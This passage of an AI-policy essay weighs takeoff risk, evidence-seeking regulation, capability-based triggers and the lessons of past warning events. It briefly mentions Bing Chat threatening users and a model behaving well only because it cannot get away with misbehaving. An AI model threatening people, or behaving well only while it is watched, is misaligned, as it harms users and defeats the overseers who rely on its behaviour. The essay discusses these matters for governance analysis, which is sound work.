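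Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see much greater danger in drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is a tool that people can control without drastic intervention. They expect its effects on society to take decades, because developing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. If they are right, policies designed to contain a superintelligence would make things "much worse". For instance, a license that only the biggest companies could afford might worsen inequality, one of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor expect from AI.

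"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, and argues that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in itself. Better cybersecurity, for example, would help against human criminals, misused AI and an AI system acting on its own, so it would be worth having even without a takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not settle how likely a takeoff is. They reject fast takeoff, but they say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify the alternatives. In 1976 the median outcome was no pandemic, but a 10% chance of one could still justify making vaccine. The longest time horizon of any AI system was also only about an hour around the time they wrote. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has made their rejection of fast takeoff harder to defend, but it is less of a problem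 for their claim that businesses and governments will adopt new systems slowly.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. But it also says that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is extraordinarily powerful, slowing down a country's defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks could be a disaster. So someone who expects AI to be extremely powerful can still fear a badly chosen restriction, a concern that Grace's argument mostly leaves out.

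How likely people think a takeoff is explains less of this dispute than it seems to. In the second Patel podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Suppose that such AI would be dangerous. A restriction that costs C and would prevent harm B is worthwhile if p × B > C, so B has to be more than

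- 5 times C at a 20% chance
- 2 times C at a 50% chance.

They would disagree about a particular restriction only if its benefit were between two and five times its cost. If the restriction had just a one in ten chance of working, that range would rise to between 20 and 50 times. Grace would still support almost any restriction, because she thinks the benefit is vastly larger than the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor would still oppose drastic measures, because they doubt both the danger and the measures' effectiveness. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected, including that the world needs a plan and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty.

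Some people oppose regulation even if it would reduce the danger. The technology newsletter Stratechery rejected a national or global authority over intelligence, preferring to "roll the dice" because "living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Reece (2026) quoted the passage but was not sure he agreed with it. This disagreement over regulation is about how to count C, so no estimate of p can resolve it. Most proposals restrict a handful of companies much more than they restrict the public, which makes the objection about freedom weaker against an audit than against a global licensing system.

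Grace is probably right that failing to prevent an AI takeover would be far worse than delaying AI by a year. But that comparison strongly supports only measures that are likely to help, and a government can't use it to identify them. The government also has to weigh the downsides of acting, which Stallones's four-cell table wrongly treated as negligible.

### Regulating for evidence first

People on both sides of this dispute could support rules whose main purpose is to gather evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this should be the first goal of AI regulation. They object to demanding strong evidence before passing the rules that would produce it.

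They argue that a lack of evidence about AI risk is only weak reassurance, because several biases affect what gets studied and published. In 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn much from the incident. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and a technology can work well until it fails badly. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

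Casper and colleagues also worry about who produces the evidence. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. In earlier debates, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print statements by opponents of AI regulation next to statements from those industries and invite readers to guess which is which.

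That comparison is clever but proves little. Honest people also ask for evidence, as Russell Alexander did in 1976, and the government would have done better to answer him. Evidence can also be biased toward alarm, as it was when flu researchers knew mostly about new strains that had caused pandemics.

Casper and colleagues may disagree less than it appears with the people they criticize. They quote an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others say that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. Requiring a company to report its safety incidents is not highly committal. A government could therefore demand strong evidence for a ban and much weaker evidence for a reporting requirement.

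A simple example shows what good questions are worth. Suppose a drastic measure would cost 20 units and prevent 100 units of harm if a threat is real, but there is only a 10% chance that it is. Acting immediately would prevent 10 units of harm on average, which is not worth the cost. Now suppose that evaluators could detect a real threat 80% of the time and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If the government acted only when they gave a warning, its average gain would be

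0.10 × 0.80 × (100 − 20) − 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 4.6 units.

The evaluators would be worth having if they cost less than that. But if their warning came so late that the measure could prevent only 50 units of harm, the gain would fall to 0.6. Below about 43 units, there would be no gain, so evidence-seeking rules need to start early.

Several American states already have rules of this kind. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. The following year California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the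 state.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for evidence-seeking policies and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have substantial room to do more. These policies take up researchers' time, and detailed disclosures could help competitors or thieves. Both drawbacks are small compared with those of a pause, but the disclosure risk is a reason to give sensitive information to a few trusted evaluators and publish only part of it.

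### Can a trigger work in time?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that the most important evidence will arrive in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This rough figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI, which he expects to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

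Irving's warning is a serious problem for any trigger that waits for proof, but a trigger can also prompt action too early. Suppose a government wanted a measure in place before AI time horizons reached 1,000 hours. That number is arbitrary, and nobody knows whether AI with that time horizon would be dangerous. If time horizons kept growing at the current rate METR reports, the government would have to start sooner on a measure that took longer to put in place.

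| Lead time | Growth during the lead time | Time horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 32 times | 31 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 320 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 830 hours |

If the government needed a lead time of 18 months, it would have to act almost immediately, because public models have already reached 27 hours, but with a lead time of one month it could wait for much better evidence. Preparing in advance shortens the lead time, which lets officials use a later trigger and reduces the chance of a false alarm.

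Measurement error would make such a trigger less reliable. METR's range for one model's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the current rate. A trigger based on several kinds of evidence, such as time horizons, the share of research that AI does and evaluators' judgment, would be harder to misread and harder for a company to manipulate.

Policymakers also have to decide what to measure. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress this fall would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This threshold is clearer than any of Britain's five tests for easing the lockdown. But evaluators can measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack much more easily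 than they can predict how many people it would hurt. Hashim complained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

Triggers work best for questions that researchers can answer by testing today's systems, such as how capable the systems are and how well companies protect them. They are much less useful for showing whether a future superintelligence would obey people. A weaker model might behave well because it has no chance of getting away with misbehaving. Christiano has a related concern that companies' risk assessments are not good enough to detect when development starts to go wrong. Irving may well be right that governments will have to decide without knowing whether a superintelligence would obey.

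Even so, his estimate of 50% reflects unresolved disagreements more than direct evidence of danger. Someone that uncertain should expect to change their mind a lot if good evidence appears, so a pause would be more useful if people spent it looking for that evidence.

### Do warning events make governments act?

Many people expect governments to act once a smaller AI disaster has shown them the danger. In 1976, the Legionnaires' deaths similarly led Congress to pass the liability bill, even though they were not evidence of a swine flu threat. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that without the deaths, the bill might still have been waiting two years later.

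The Option Space looked at how often such events have led to international agreements. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 led to two binding treaties within five months, on notifying other countries of accidents and on helping them respond. Radioactive fallout had crossed many borders, and workers at a Swedish power plant had detected it two days after the explosion, while the Soviet Union was still hiding the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating, led only to a non-binding plan.

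The response to damage to the ozone layer took much longer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying it, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the problem urgent, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the United Nations had already built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

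The Option Space concludes that warning events lead to agreements mainly when institutions, solutions and political support are already in place, the cause is clear and the harm crosses borders. It examined only a few famous cases, so these conditions are a rough guide. AI falls short on some of them. No international AI agency has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had at the time of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and companies and governments may dispute whether an AI system or its user caused an incident.

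Warnings about AI have already had some effect. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led several countries to set up AI safety institutes, but it did not produce a binding treaty. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the AI policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks, but it began to take them more seriously because the model could carry out cyberattacks. A demonstration of what AI could do was enough to cause this shift, without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

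Eight months later, Congress still had not passed any of the three main bills. A worse incident might speed them up, but urgency can produce bad laws as well as necessary ones. Members may vote on bills they have not read, as the House did in 1976. If legislators work out the details of AI bills before the next incident, they will be less likely to panic and pass whatever is available, or to spend another 18 months building what they need.
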